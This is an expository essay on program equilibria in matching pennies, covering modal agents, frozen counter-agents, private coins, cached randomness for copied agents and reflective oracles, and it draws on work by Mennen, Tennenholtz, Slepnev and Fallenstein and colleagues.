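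PerseveranceBot's move may never settle, so it is not a modal agent. If two PerseveranceBots play each other and both start with H, their moves cycle forever through (H,H), (H,T), (T,T) and (T,H). Mennen therefore stops the program from updating after a fixed number of steps. The resulting agent, here called the frozen counter-agent, replies at each world up to w<sub>N+1</sub> to the opponent's move at the previous world. After that, it repeats its move from w<sub>N+1</sub>.

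To see that the frozen counter-agent is a modal agent, write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. This formula is true at the first n worlds of the chain and false at all later ones, so it can serve as a clock. The formula

Dₙ = □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥

is true at wₙ and at no other world. At any world after wₙ, the statement □(Dₙ → the opponent plays H) is therefore true exactly when the opponent plays H at wₙ. With finitely many such statements, the agent can look up each of the opponent's moves from w0 to w<sub>N</sub>, and the clock determines which one to answer. Every mention of the opponent's move is inside a box, as the definition requires. The agent consults no test agents, so it has rank 0.

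When PerseveranceBot plays each agent in a finite set of modal agents, both players settle at some world. If N is at least as large as the latest of these worlds, freezing PerseveranceBot after w<sub>N</sub> changes none of its moves, because its reply to each agent would have stayed the same from then on. The frozen counter-agent with this N is a modal agent and beats every agent in the set.

Agents of higher rank need a little more care because they also ask how their opponent plays against their test agents, and freezing must not change those answers either. Mennen's short proof does not spell this out, but we can fix it by adding the test agents to the set, along with any test agents they consult in turn. Each agent consults only finitely many others, so the enlarged set is still finite, and we can choose an N that works for all of it.

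**A distribution over modal agents puts almost all its weight on finitely many of them.** Each modal agent consists of finitely many symbols, so we can put all modal agents in one infinite list. Their probabilities add to 1, so for any ε > 0 some finite part of the list has total probability greater than 1 − ε. By the second step, the other player has an agent that beats everything in that part, so this agent wins with probability greater than 1 − ε.

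The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium neither player could gain by switching, so each would have to win with probability 1, but exactly one player wins each match. There is also no approximate equilibrium, in which each player could gain only a little by switching. Whatever distributions the players choose, one of them wins at most half the time and could win nearly all the time by submitting a suitable frozen counter-agent.

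### The frozen counter-agent against modal UDT

The following calculation is new. The matcher is modal UDT with proofs in PA. As before, it checks the winning outcome before the losing one and H before T. The mismatcher is a frozen counter-agent that starts with H.

| World | Conclusion the matcher acts on | Matcher | Mismatcher | Matcher's move that the mismatcher answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
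| w0 | H wins | H | H | none |
| w1 | H wins | H | T | H at w0 |
| w2 | T wins | T | T | H at w1 |
| w3 | T wins | T | H | T at w2 |
| w4 | none | default | H | T at w3 |
| w5 and later | none | default | opposite of the default | default at w4 |

The first four pairs of moves are the same as when modal UDT plays itself. By w4 these moves have refuted all four of the matcher's conditionals, so the matcher plays its default from then on. At w4 the mismatcher is still replying to the T that the matcher played at w3. It first replies to the default at w5, and from then on it wins whether the default is H or T.

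The mismatcher needs N to be at least 4 for this, because it has to look up the matcher's move at w4. If N is 2 or 3, its last reply is to a T, so it keeps playing H. It then wins if the matcher's default is T and loses if the default is H. If N is 0 or 1, its last reply is to an H, so it keeps playing T. The matcher can then prove that T wins, so it plays T without using its default.

The matcher's author can respond by giving modal UDT a stronger theory. Suppose the mismatcher is frozen at N and the matcher searches for proofs in PA+N. The extra axiom of PA+N is false at every world before w<sub>N</sub>, so all the matcher's conditionals count as provable up to and including w<sub>N</sub>, and the matcher plays H at all these worlds. The mismatcher's last reply is to this H, so it plays T from then on. The matcher can then prove that T wins, so it switches to T at w<sub>N+1</sub> and wins.

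The mismatcher's author can then raise N again. Against modal UDT with PA+n, a frozen counter-agent wins if N is at least n + 4. The matcher's sequence of moves takes a few worlds to play out after the extra axiom becomes true at wₙ, and a larger N lets the mismatcher wait until the sequence has finished. The matcher's author can respond with an even stronger theory, and neither author can find an agent that the other cannot beat.

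### A contest in consistency assumptions

The numbers in this exchange measure how much each agent assumes about the consistency of PA. Modal UDT makes this assumption explicitly, through the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ of PA+n. The frozen counter-agent's assumption is less obvious, but if its opponent has settled by w<sub>N</sub>, the counter-agent's final lookup gives the same answer as a search for a proof in PA+N that the opponent plays H. So the winning agent assumes enough consistency to prove which move its opponent ends up making.

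When two frozen counter-agents play each other, the one with the larger N always wins, because the other stops changing its move first and the agent with the larger N can still reply to that final move. If both have the same N, the outcome depends on N and on their moves at w0. For instance, when both start with H, the matcher wins if N is odd and the mismatcher wins if N is even.

Apart from these ties, choosing an agent is like writing down a whole number in a game where the larger number wins. That game has no equilibrium either. Whatever distribution one player draws a number from, almost all of the probability lies below some finite bound, and the other player can name a number above it. Mennen uses the same argument in the proof about modal agents.

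Since PA is sound, an agent can make any number of consistency assumptions without assuming anything false. But every modal agent has a finite formula, so its author must choose some N, and the other author can always choose a larger one.

Assuming more consistency does not help every agent. It did not keep the first mismatcher from losing the two small matches, and it can make modal UDT lose. These agents use the extra assumption at every world, so strengthening it also changes their early moves and, with them, their opponent's later ones. By contrast, raising N in a frozen counter-agent leaves its moves from w0 to w(N+1) unchanged, so the opponent has no new moves to react to until the counter-agent has observed it for longer. The theorem guarantees that every modal agent loses to frozen counter-agents with a large enough N.

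In the modal combat version, neither player can guarantee a positive chance of winning, whereas in ordinary matching pennies each can guarantee 1/2. Whatever distribution over agents a player chooses, the opponent has replies that bring that player's chance of winning as close to 0 as desired. The contest would have an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player chose from a finite list of programs, but there are infinitely many modal agents.

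This does not mean that both players earn 0, since every match has a winner. If each author draws an agent from a fixed distribution for their role, for example, the matcher has a definite probability of winning. But no such pair of distributions is an equilibrium, because at least one author would do much better by switching to another distribution.

### Why a random choice of agent does not hide the move

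Drawing an agent at random differs from tossing a coin for the move. Suppose the matcher's author tosses a fair coin to decide whether to submit an agent that always plays H or one that always plays T. In ordinary matching pennies, choosing between H and T this way would win half the time against any opponent. Here, the mismatcher's author can submit an agent that plays T if it can prove that the matcher plays H, and otherwise plays H. This agent beats both matchers, so the matcher's author always loses.

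The mismatcher's author has to submit an agent without knowing how the coin landed, but the mismatcher itself reads the code of the agent that the toss selected. The matcher is deterministic by the time the mismatcher searches for a proof. The author does not need to guess the toss, because one agent can contain the right reply to each result.

Choosing the default at random fails for the same reason. The mismatchers in the two small matches could not prove which default the matcher would play, but a frozen counter-agent that starts with H and has N = 2 can find out. It settles at (T,H) against the matcher with default T and at (H,T) against the one with default H, so it wins both. The random choice gave equal odds only because the mismatcher's author was not allowed to submit this agent.

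Mennen likewise distinguishes between the players, who can select their agents at random, and the agents, which are deterministic. Selecting agents at random can still be useful in games where the players want to coordinate, because the other agents can read the result and act on it. In matching pennies, an agent loses its even chance of winning if its opponent can read the result before choosing a move.

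## Giving the agents private coins

A coin can still protect the matcher if the agent, rather than its author, tosses it. Suppose the matcher's program tosses a fair coin after the mismatcher has read the program, then plays the side that lands up. Even if the mismatcher proves everything provable about the program, it learns only that H and T are equally likely, so either reply wins half the time. Mennen proposes this remedy for the missing equilibrium. It restores the value of the game with a one-line program, and the program's author does not have to outguess anyone.

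The coin has to be private, which means that the opponent cannot read or predict the outcome even though it can read the code.

### Mixed-strategy modal agents

The modal agents considered so far choose between actions, while Mennen's mixed-strategy modal agents choose from a finite list of mixed strategies. They search for proofs about the probabilities of the other players' moves instead of the moves themselves. Each question is whether a particular polynomial inequality with integer coefficients holds for another player's probabilities. The definition is otherwise the same, with one formula for each mixed strategy on the list instead of one for each action. The earlier deterministic agents are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

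In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the matcher plays H and q the probability that the mismatcher plays H. Consider a matcher that plays H if it can prove that q > 1/2. Otherwise, it plays T if it can prove that q < 1/2, and tosses a fair coin if it can prove neither. The mismatcher makes the same checks on p but plays the opposite moves, and it also tosses a fair coin if both checks fail. The table gives a new calculation of this match along the chain of worlds.

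| World | □(q > 1/2) | □(q < 1/2) | □(p > 1/2) | □(p < 1/2) | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | 0 |
| w1 | false | true | true | false | 0 | 0 |
| w2 | false | true | false | false | 0 | 1/2 |
| w3 and later | false | false | false | false | 1/2 | 1/2 |

As in the match between two modal UDT agents, the searches find nothing in the end and both players use their defaults. But each default is now a fair coin flip, so each player wins half the time.

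This matcher wins with probability at least 1/2 against any opponent. Because PA is sound, the matcher plays H only if q is above 1/2, winning with probability q, and T only if q is below 1/2, winning with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it tosses the coin and wins with probability 1/2. The frozen counter-agents therefore cannot beat it, however large their N.

The matcher's proof search helps only against a player with a provable bias. Against a mismatcher that always plays H, it proves that q > 1/2 and wins every time, whereas a matcher that only tosses a coin would win half the time. When the opponent also guarantees itself 1/2, the matcher can't get more than 1/2 even with proofs, because the two payoffs sum to 1.

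### Why the probabilities are algebraic

Mennen allows only algebraic numbers as probabilities. A number is algebraic if it is a root of some non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients. The number 1/2 is a root of 2x − 1, and √2/2 is a root of 2x² − 1, but π is not a root of any such polynomial.

The restriction keeps the agents computable. A program can store an algebraic number exactly, as a polynomial and an interval that contains only one of its roots, and PA can decide any polynomial inequality between algebraic numbers. At each world in the chain, every agent has a definite list of algebraic probabilities, so one can check the inequalities and work out the boxed statements as before. If the agents could use arbitrary real numbers, or test arbitrary conditions on them, some would have no finite description from which one could compute their behaviour.

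The available probabilities must include some irrational numbers, because some games with three or more players and whole-number payoffs have equilibria only at irrational probabilities. The proof of Mennen's Theorem 5 shows that algebraic probabilities are always enough if the payoffs are algebraic.

### Every such game has an equilibrium

Theorem 5 states that every game between mixed-strategy modal agents has a Nash equilibrium that the players can reach without choosing their agents at random. The proof starts from the underlying game, in which the players choose actions directly.

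1. The underlying game has finitely many players and actions, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.
2. One can write the claim that an equilibrium exists using only addition, multiplication, comparison, and quantifiers over numbers. In matching pennies, let W = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) be the matcher's chance of winning. The claim is that there are p and q between 0 and 1 with W ≥ q, W ≥ 1 − q, 1 − W ≥ p and 1 − W ≥ 1 − p. The first two inequalities state that the matcher gains nothing by switching to H or to T, and the last two state the same for the mismatcher.
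3. Any claim of this form that is true of the real numbers is also true of the real algebraic numbers. (In the language of logic, the algebraic numbers are an elementary substructure of the reals.) So the underlying game has an equilibrium with algebraic probabilities.
4. Each player submits an agent that plays its part of this equilibrium whatever it can prove. If one player submits a different agent, that agent settles on some mixed strategy, and the others do not react. The switch therefore gains no more than it would in the underlying game, which is nothing.

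In matching pennies, both agents therefore toss a fair coin and earn 1/2.

The agents constructed in the proof do not search for proofs, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same construction gives two agents that always defect. Private coins guarantee an equilibrium, but not one that is good for the players. Mennen's later theorems address that harder problem.

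### Program equilibrium and the folk theorem

Economists had already given programs private coins in a setting without proof search. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies Nash equilibria between programs that output mixed strategies instead of definite moves. A computer only runs the programs. The players then carry out the resulting strategies at the same time, so no program can react to another's coin toss.

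Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. He also points out that a real program has finite precision, so with k binary digits it can specify a probability only to within 2⁻ᵏ. This does not matter in matching pennies, because one binary digit is enough to write 1/2 exactly.

His main result, a folk theorem named after similar results for repeated games, is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by mixing independently and it gives each of them at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest expected payoff the others can hold that player to with mixed strategies when the player makes the best reply to those strategies. In a two-player game, this is also the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee.

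To prove it, Tennenholtz takes any mixed strategies that produce such payoffs and has every player submit the same program. The program compares the other programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays its player's mixed strategy. If one player's program differs, it plays its part in holding that player to the threat point, so no player can gain by switching programs.

This method sustains mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies, it can only give each player 1/2, because each player's threat point is the value of the game, 1/2, and the two payoffs add up to 1.

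Comparing texts is fragile. In a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains that an extra space, or the same condition written the other way round, is enough to break cooperation between two such programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes these equilibria as "very brittle" and studies programs that run their opponents instead. The fragility does no harm in matching pennies. If the chosen strategy is a fair coin toss, so is the punishment, and the program makes the same toss whether or not the texts match.

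*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result for two players to payoffs that require correlated play, in which the players' random choices depend on each other. One of its examples adds a third option to matching pennies. A trend setter and a copier each choose style A, choose style B, or relinquish. If both choose a style, the copier wins when the styles match and the trend setter wins when they differ. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1. If only one player relinquishes, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both relinquish, both get 0.

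Each player's threat point is 2, because an opponent can hold the player to that by tossing a fair coin to choose between the styles. If the players mix independently, the best payoff they can both get is 3⅛, with each relinquishing 3/8 of the time. If one shared coin decides who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average. Correlation helps here because the players can waste up to 10 by failing to coordinate. It cannot help in ordinary matching pennies, because every outcome there has the same total.

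### When the opponent can read the coin

Kalai and colleagues use commitment devices that, unlike Tennenholtz's programs, output one definite action. In the same game between trend setter and copier, a player who wants to punish with equal odds must therefore choose at random between a device that punishes with style A and one that punishes with style B. Without a further restriction, this coin would not be private, because the opponent's device could detect which punishment is coming. Their construction keeps the coin private by not allowing any device to respond to the particular action that its opponent holds in reserve as a punishment.

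Without such a rule, the matcher in matching pennies gets 0 if the mismatcher can always read its coin. If the mismatcher reads the coin with probability s and otherwise knows nothing about it, the matcher wins with probability (1 − s)/2. The matcher's expected payoff is therefore 1/4 when s = 1/2.

If both players can read both coins, then once the coins have landed, two deterministic programs face each other, which is the contest that has no equilibrium. Adding more coins helps only if at least one stays hidden from the opponent. For example, a matcher could toss ten fair coins and play H when the number of heads is even. The opponent would have to read all ten to predict the move, because any nine leave H and T equally likely.

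For the same reason, a pseudo-random generator can't replace a coin if its seed is in the program. The generator deterministically computes digits that look random from a starting number, the seed, so PA can prove what each digit is.

Cryptography offers a partial way around this. Kalai and colleagues consider two parents who dispute custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get nothing. They could sign a contract under which each submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first parent insists and the second yields, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. This is matching pennies with payoffs of 3 and 2, and a parent who picks either number with equal odds averages 2.5 whatever the other does. Instead of using envelopes, each parent could openly submit a large number that is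 the product of either two or three primes. The parent who chose the primes can show how many there are, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find out in practice.

That protection works only if the opponent's computing power is limited. The idealised agents in this field can find a proof of any length, and PA proves how many prime factors each number has. Such an agent would work out the result of the toss from the product, so a toss would be safe only if it left no trace in anything the agent can examine.

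### Two copies of Alice, and Bob

Even with unreadable coins, an equilibrium may fail to exist if one player acts in several places. Theorem 5 assumes that each player's agent makes a single choice with a single coin, but a program can run as several copies, each with its own coin. In game theory this is a form of imperfect recall, in which a player does not know something it knew or did elsewhere. One of the reasons *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives for studying such games is that copies of an agent may not share their knowledge.

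The usual strategies for these games are behavioural strategies, which assign probabilities to the actions at each decision point, with each choice drawn independently. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example of a game with no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, it is computationally hard even to decide whether such a game has one.

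Slepnev discusses a version of Wichardt's game in *Cached correlated randomization*. Two copies of Alice, with the same source code, each go to one of two coffee shops, North or South. They cannot communicate, and they get 5 if they meet. Bob also picks a shop. Alice loses 1 if he joins both copies, and his payoff is always the negative of hers. The table gives Alice's payoffs.

| | Bob at North | Bob at South |
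|---|---|---|
| **Both copies at North** | 4 | 5 |
| **Both copies at South** | 5 | 4 |
| **Copies at different shops** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each copy independently goes to North with probability x, and Bob goes there with probability y. Alice's expected payoff is

x²(5 − y) + (1 − x)²(4 + y).

Alice gets 5 − y if she sends both copies to North for certain, and 4 + y if she sends both to South. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, then x² is less than x and (1 − x)² is less than 1 − x, so she gets less than the better of these two payoffs. So her best reply to any strategy of Bob's is to send both copies to one shop. Bob's best reply is to go to that shop, and Alice would then prefer the other one, so there is no equilibrium.

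Alice is like the mismatcher in matching pennies, except that her two copies must make the same move. If each copy tossed its own fair coin, Bob couldn't predict where they would go, but the copies would miss each other half the time, for an average payoff of 2.25. She does better by always sending both copies to one fixed shop, which guarantees her 4 even if Bob follows them. Bob can hold her to an average of 4.5 by tossing a fair coin, but with independent coins she can't guarantee herself more than 4.

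(One could also read the description as giving Alice −1 in total, instead of 4, when Bob finds both copies. There is still no equilibrium. Independent coins then guarantee her 1, and Bob can hold her to 2.)

### Cached random numbers

Alice could close the gap if both copies used the same coin, but UDT does not give them a shared coin, even in the later version, UDT1.1. As Slepnev explains in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, UDT1.1 looks for proofs about what would happen if all its copies adopted a certain mapping from observations to actions. Under such a mapping, each copy can toss its own coin, but there is no way to make the separate coins agree.

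Slepnev's solution is for Alice, if she expects to play games of this kind, to generate a long list of random numbers in advance and store it in memory, so that every future copy has the same list. Both copies then look up the same entry and go to North if it is even and to South if it is odd. They always meet, and Bob finds them half the time wherever he goes, so Alice gets (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. If Bob also tosses a fair coin, neither he nor Alice can gain by changing strategy, so the game has an equilibrium. Slepnev calls an agent that prepares in this way "UDT1.2".

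He argues for the change on grounds of reflective consistency, the idea that an agent should not want to replace how it decides. An ordinary UDT agent that foresaw such games would choose to store the numbers, so a better-designed agent would do so from the start. The argument is convincing, since storing the list is easy and raises Alice's guarantee, but it applies only to an agent that foresees the game before its copies separate.

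Slepnev himself doubts whether the change deserves a version number, since UDT never specified how an agent should behave against other players.

Caching also changes the game it is meant to solve. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) calls behavioural strategies the more natural choice under imperfect recall because they do not require memory. Alice's list gives her such a memory, which lets her choose a whole plan at random before the game begins, and finite games always have equilibria in random choices of plans. Wichardt's result therefore still holds for agents whose copies share only their code.

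Another response is to keep the independent coins and change what counts as an equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define several kinds of "multiselves" equilibrium and prove that every finite game has at least one of each kind. The idea is to treat a player's separate decisions as if different selves made them. If each copy of Alice takes the other copy's behaviour as given, three fair coins are stable, because no copy can gain by changing its own odds. The outcome in which everyone goes to North is also stable, since a copy that left alone would miss the other. Alice gets 2.25 with the fair coins and 4 when everyone goes to North, so she does worse in both cases than with the shared list.

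The list works only if the copies agree on which entry to use. If one copy has already used an entry in another game, the two copies will look up different numbers and will meet only as often as if they had tossed separate coins. The list must also stay secret from the moment Alice writes it until the last copy has used it, whereas a fresh coin has to stay secret only between the toss and the move. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, two players use shared randomness to coordinate where independent choices fail, but they have no opponent to hide it from.

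A reader of Slepnev's post remarked that pseudo-random digits worked out in one's head, from a seed such as the date, would be good enough, and they would be if Bob did not know the method. But if he can read Alice's source code, he can compute the same digits, and if he can read her memory, he can look them up. He is then always at the right shop, and Alice gets only the 4 she could have had without random numbers.

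## Putting the randomness in the oracle

A private coin works in matching pennies because the matcher's author knows which game the program will play and writes the coin into it. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted agents that don't need to be prepared for a particular game. They criticize game theory for starting from a list of players, when a player in the physical world is an object like any other. In their model, an agent has a description of its whole environment, which may contain other agents, and picks the action with the best consequences. The agent's program contains no mixed strategy, and any randomness in its play comes from the oracle that answers its questions about the environment.

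Fallenstein had already proposed a more abstract model of this kind in *Topological truth predicates* (2014). In a comment on it, Christiano suggested a presentation closer to computer science. He had discussed this presentation with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and then worked on it with Taylor.

### Why a halting oracle is not enough

In matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both predict each other and act on their predictions, even with a halting oracle. The oracle lets the matcher find out what any ordinary program will play, but not what a mismatcher with its own halting oracle will play, because a halting oracle only answers questions about programs that don't use one. A stronger oracle could answer questions about that mismatcher, but the mismatcher could then use the stronger oracle too. Fallenstein and colleagues cite the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987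 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot also take part in the game.

A question about a program's actual output may have no consistent answer. If a program asks whether it will output 1 and then outputs the opposite of the answer, every definite answer is wrong. The earlier proof-searching agents avoid this problem by asking only whether a proof exists. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid it by having programs ask about probabilities and letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

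### What a reflective oracle answers

The programs in this model can toss coins with any rational odds and can consult an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, r), where r is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M is a program that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. Roughly, the query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than r. M may itself consult O. The oracle is reflective if it answers every query as follows:

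- If M outputs 1 with probability above r, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below r, O answers 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly r, O may answer 1 with any probability.

Each call to the oracle gets a fresh, independent answer, even if a program has made the same query before.

The program L makes the query (L, 1/2) about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is above 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so O should always answer 0, which contradicts x being above 1/2. A similar contradiction follows if x is below 1/2. At x = 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and O can randomise.

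Later work extends the definition to programs that may run forever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), which studies a single predictor rather than games, uses a version in which every program has a cut-off value. The oracle answers 1 to thresholds below the cut-off and 0 to thresholds above it. The cut-off must be at least the probability that the program outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. If the program always halts, these bounds are equal and the definition reduces to the one above.

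### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof looks for a table of probabilities that is consistent with itself. The table has an entry for every query, which gives the probability that the oracle answers 1, and an entry for every program, which gives the probability that the program outputs 1. Two rules say how to revise a table:

- The new entry for a query is 1 if the program's old entry is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1.
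- The new entry for a program comes from looking one step ahead. If the first step is a coin toss, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the two possible continuations, weighted by the odds. An oracle call works the same way, with the query's old entry as the odds. If the program has already halted, the new entry is its output.

A table that is a possible revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists under certain conditions. One is that the possible revisions of each table form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two revisions is also a revision. The oracle must be able to randomise to meet this condition. If it could answer only 0 or 1 at the threshold, the averages in between would be missing, and there might be no such table, as the program L shows.

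The table has infinitely many entries, so the proof uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) that this kind of argument also needs a technical condition on the space of tables, which holds because there are only countably many entries.

One can find the oracle's answers to a finite set of queries by solving an ordinary game, provided that the programs in the set ask only about each other and the number of calls each makes has a fixed limit. Fallenstein and colleagues assign each query a player whose mixed strategy gives the oracle's answer. Other players supply independent copies of the answer for repeated calls. Each copying player plays a variant of matching pennies against an auxiliary player, which forces the copy to have the same probability as the original answer. With n queries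 and at most b calls per program, the game has n(2b + 1) players.

### Matching pennies with a reflective oracle

The following calculation is new. An output of 1 means H and an output of 0 means T. The matcher asks the oracle whether the mismatcher plays H with probability above 1/2, then plays H on yes and T on no. The mismatcher asks the same question about the matcher and plays T on yes and H on no. Let p be the probability that the matcher plays H, and q the probability that the mismatcher does.

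| Assumed q | Answer to the matcher | p | Answer to the mismatcher | Resulting q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | yes | 1 | yes | 0, a contradiction |
| Below 1/2 | no | 0 | no | 1, a contradiction |
| Exactly 1/2 | yes or no | 1/2 | yes or no | 1/2 |

In the last row, p must be 1/2, since any other value would force the mismatcher to play one side for certain. The oracle therefore answers yes to each player half the time. The two answers are independent, so the moves agree half the time and each player earns 1/2. Finding these answers with the construction above would require solving a six-player game, because there are two queries and each program makes one call.

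The mismatcher might try to exploit the oracle by asking the same question as the matcher, whether the mismatcher plays H with probability above 1/2, and playing the opposite of the answer. This mismatcher is the program L. If both players received the same answer, it would always win. But the answers are independent, so it learns nothing about the matcher's answer and wins half the time. As with a private coin, the matcher would lose this protection if the mismatcher could read the matcher's answer.

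This matcher wins at least half the time against any program covered by the definition of a query. If the mismatcher favours one side, the oracle reports which side and the matcher plays it. If it favours neither, the matcher wins half the time whatever the oracle answers. The mixed-strategy modal agents had the same guarantee, but they could exploit a bias only if they could prove it.

### The Nash theorem

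The players in the last calculation each had a question written for matching pennies. Fallenstein and colleagues give a general recipe for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let U₁ be the agent's expected payoff if action 1 replaces its choice in the environment, with everything else left as it is, and let U₀ be the same for action 0. A program E outputs 1 with probability

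(U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 when action 1 is better and below 1/2 when action 0 is better. The agent queries the oracle with (E, 1/2) and takes the action it returns. The oracle can answer without running E, so two agents that reason about each other do not loop forever. An agent with more than two actions compares them in turn, keeping the better one each time.

For the matcher, U₁ = q and U₀ = 1 − q, so E outputs 1 with probability q, which gives the question used above. For the mismatcher, E outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, so the mismatcher asks whether the matcher favours T, and plays H if the answer is yes. Both players again choose H or T with equal odds and get a payoff of 1/2 each.

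The general theorem is that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. If one of an agent's two actions is strictly better, a reflective oracle must return that action. If they are equally good, the oracle may return either, and any mixture is a best reply. So every agent plays a best reply to the others, and the probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. Reversing these steps proves the converse.

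The theorem also explains why an indifferent agent plays the equilibrium odds. The matcher has no reason of its own to prefer 1/2 to any other probability. But if it played any other odds, the mismatcher would have a definite best reply, and the oracle's answer to the matcher would then be wrong. The oracle's odds must therefore be consistent across all the players' questions.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's discussion of choices that still look best after the agent takes into account that it has made them. If the players of matching pennies can predict each other, tossing a fair coin passes this test, but playing heads fails it for the matcher, because the mismatcher will have predicted heads and played tails.

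### What the agents gain and lose

Proof-searching agents often find no proof, and their defaults then decide the game. Agents that use a reflective oracle need no default, because the oracle answers every query. Their programmers also don't have to compete over who assumes more consistency, as programmers did with the frozen counter-agents.

However, the guarantee of 1/2 does not automatically extend to matches against proof-searching agents. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. An agent that can find proofs of any length may therefore be able to do things that the programs in this model cannot, and the oracle is not guaranteed to answer questions about it correctly. Agents with a fixed limit on proof length avoid this problem because they are ordinary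 programs.

The main drawback is that the agents no longer cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, the expected payoff is 2c/3 for cooperating and 2c/3 + 1/3 for defecting. If action 1 is to cooperate, E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, whatever c is. Since this is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent defects even against an exact copy of itself.

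The agent defects because it reasons causally. It evaluates each action by changing its own choice while holding the opponent's fixed. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't require this, and a different agent could cooperate if the oracle reports that its opponent cooperates with probability above 1/2. Against a copy of itself, though, this agent may cooperate always, never or half the time, since all three are consistent with a reflective oracle. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that FairBot, a similar agent that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, always cooperates with a copy of itself.

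Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep reflective oracles but change how the agents reason. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else in the world, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Two identical agents can then cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each expects the other to choose as it does. The paper argues that this evidential reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. A causal decision theorist would reply that the other agent's choice does not depend on this agent's, so defecting still gives a higher payoff. Reflective oracles can be used with either kind of agent, so they do not settle the dispute.

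A second drawback appears in games with several equilibria. Suppose two players each get 1 if their moves agree and 0 if they differ. Depending on the oracle, both may play H, both may play T, or each may independently play H with probability 1/2. Each player earns 1 in the first two cases but only 1/2 on average in the third. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it, so the theory does not predict which one will occur. The agents cannot influence the selection, and the oracle may produce an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another.

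### Beliefs that include the other players

So far each agent has known the other's program. Leike and colleagues ask whether agents can instead learn what the others will do by playing repeatedly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best action given those beliefs eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. They assumed that each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

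This condition is hard to meet because the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their set contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may lie outside the set.

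Their solution is the set of all strategies that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. The set contains every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs about the set itself. To find a best reply, a program has to compare the values of its actions. It could approximate the two values ever more closely, but if they were equal, no approximation would establish that. The oracle avoids this problem by returning either action when there is a tie. The resulting strategy may be random, although a deterministic best reply also exists outside the set.

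Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. At stage k, the program has approximate answers to the first k queries. It runs the programs in these queries for k steps to check for contradictions, then tries to extend the answers to one more query, and backtracks if it cannot. Although the guesses converge, nobody can tell from the sequence how close the current guess is to the oracle's answer.

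A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know the rules of the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing which game it is. The matcher keeps playing H, H, T and wins two thirds of the rounds, because the mismatcher always plays H. The mismatcher could win every round by playing T, T, H, but it never tries this because it starts out nearly certain that any departure from H would bring a payoff of 0 forever.

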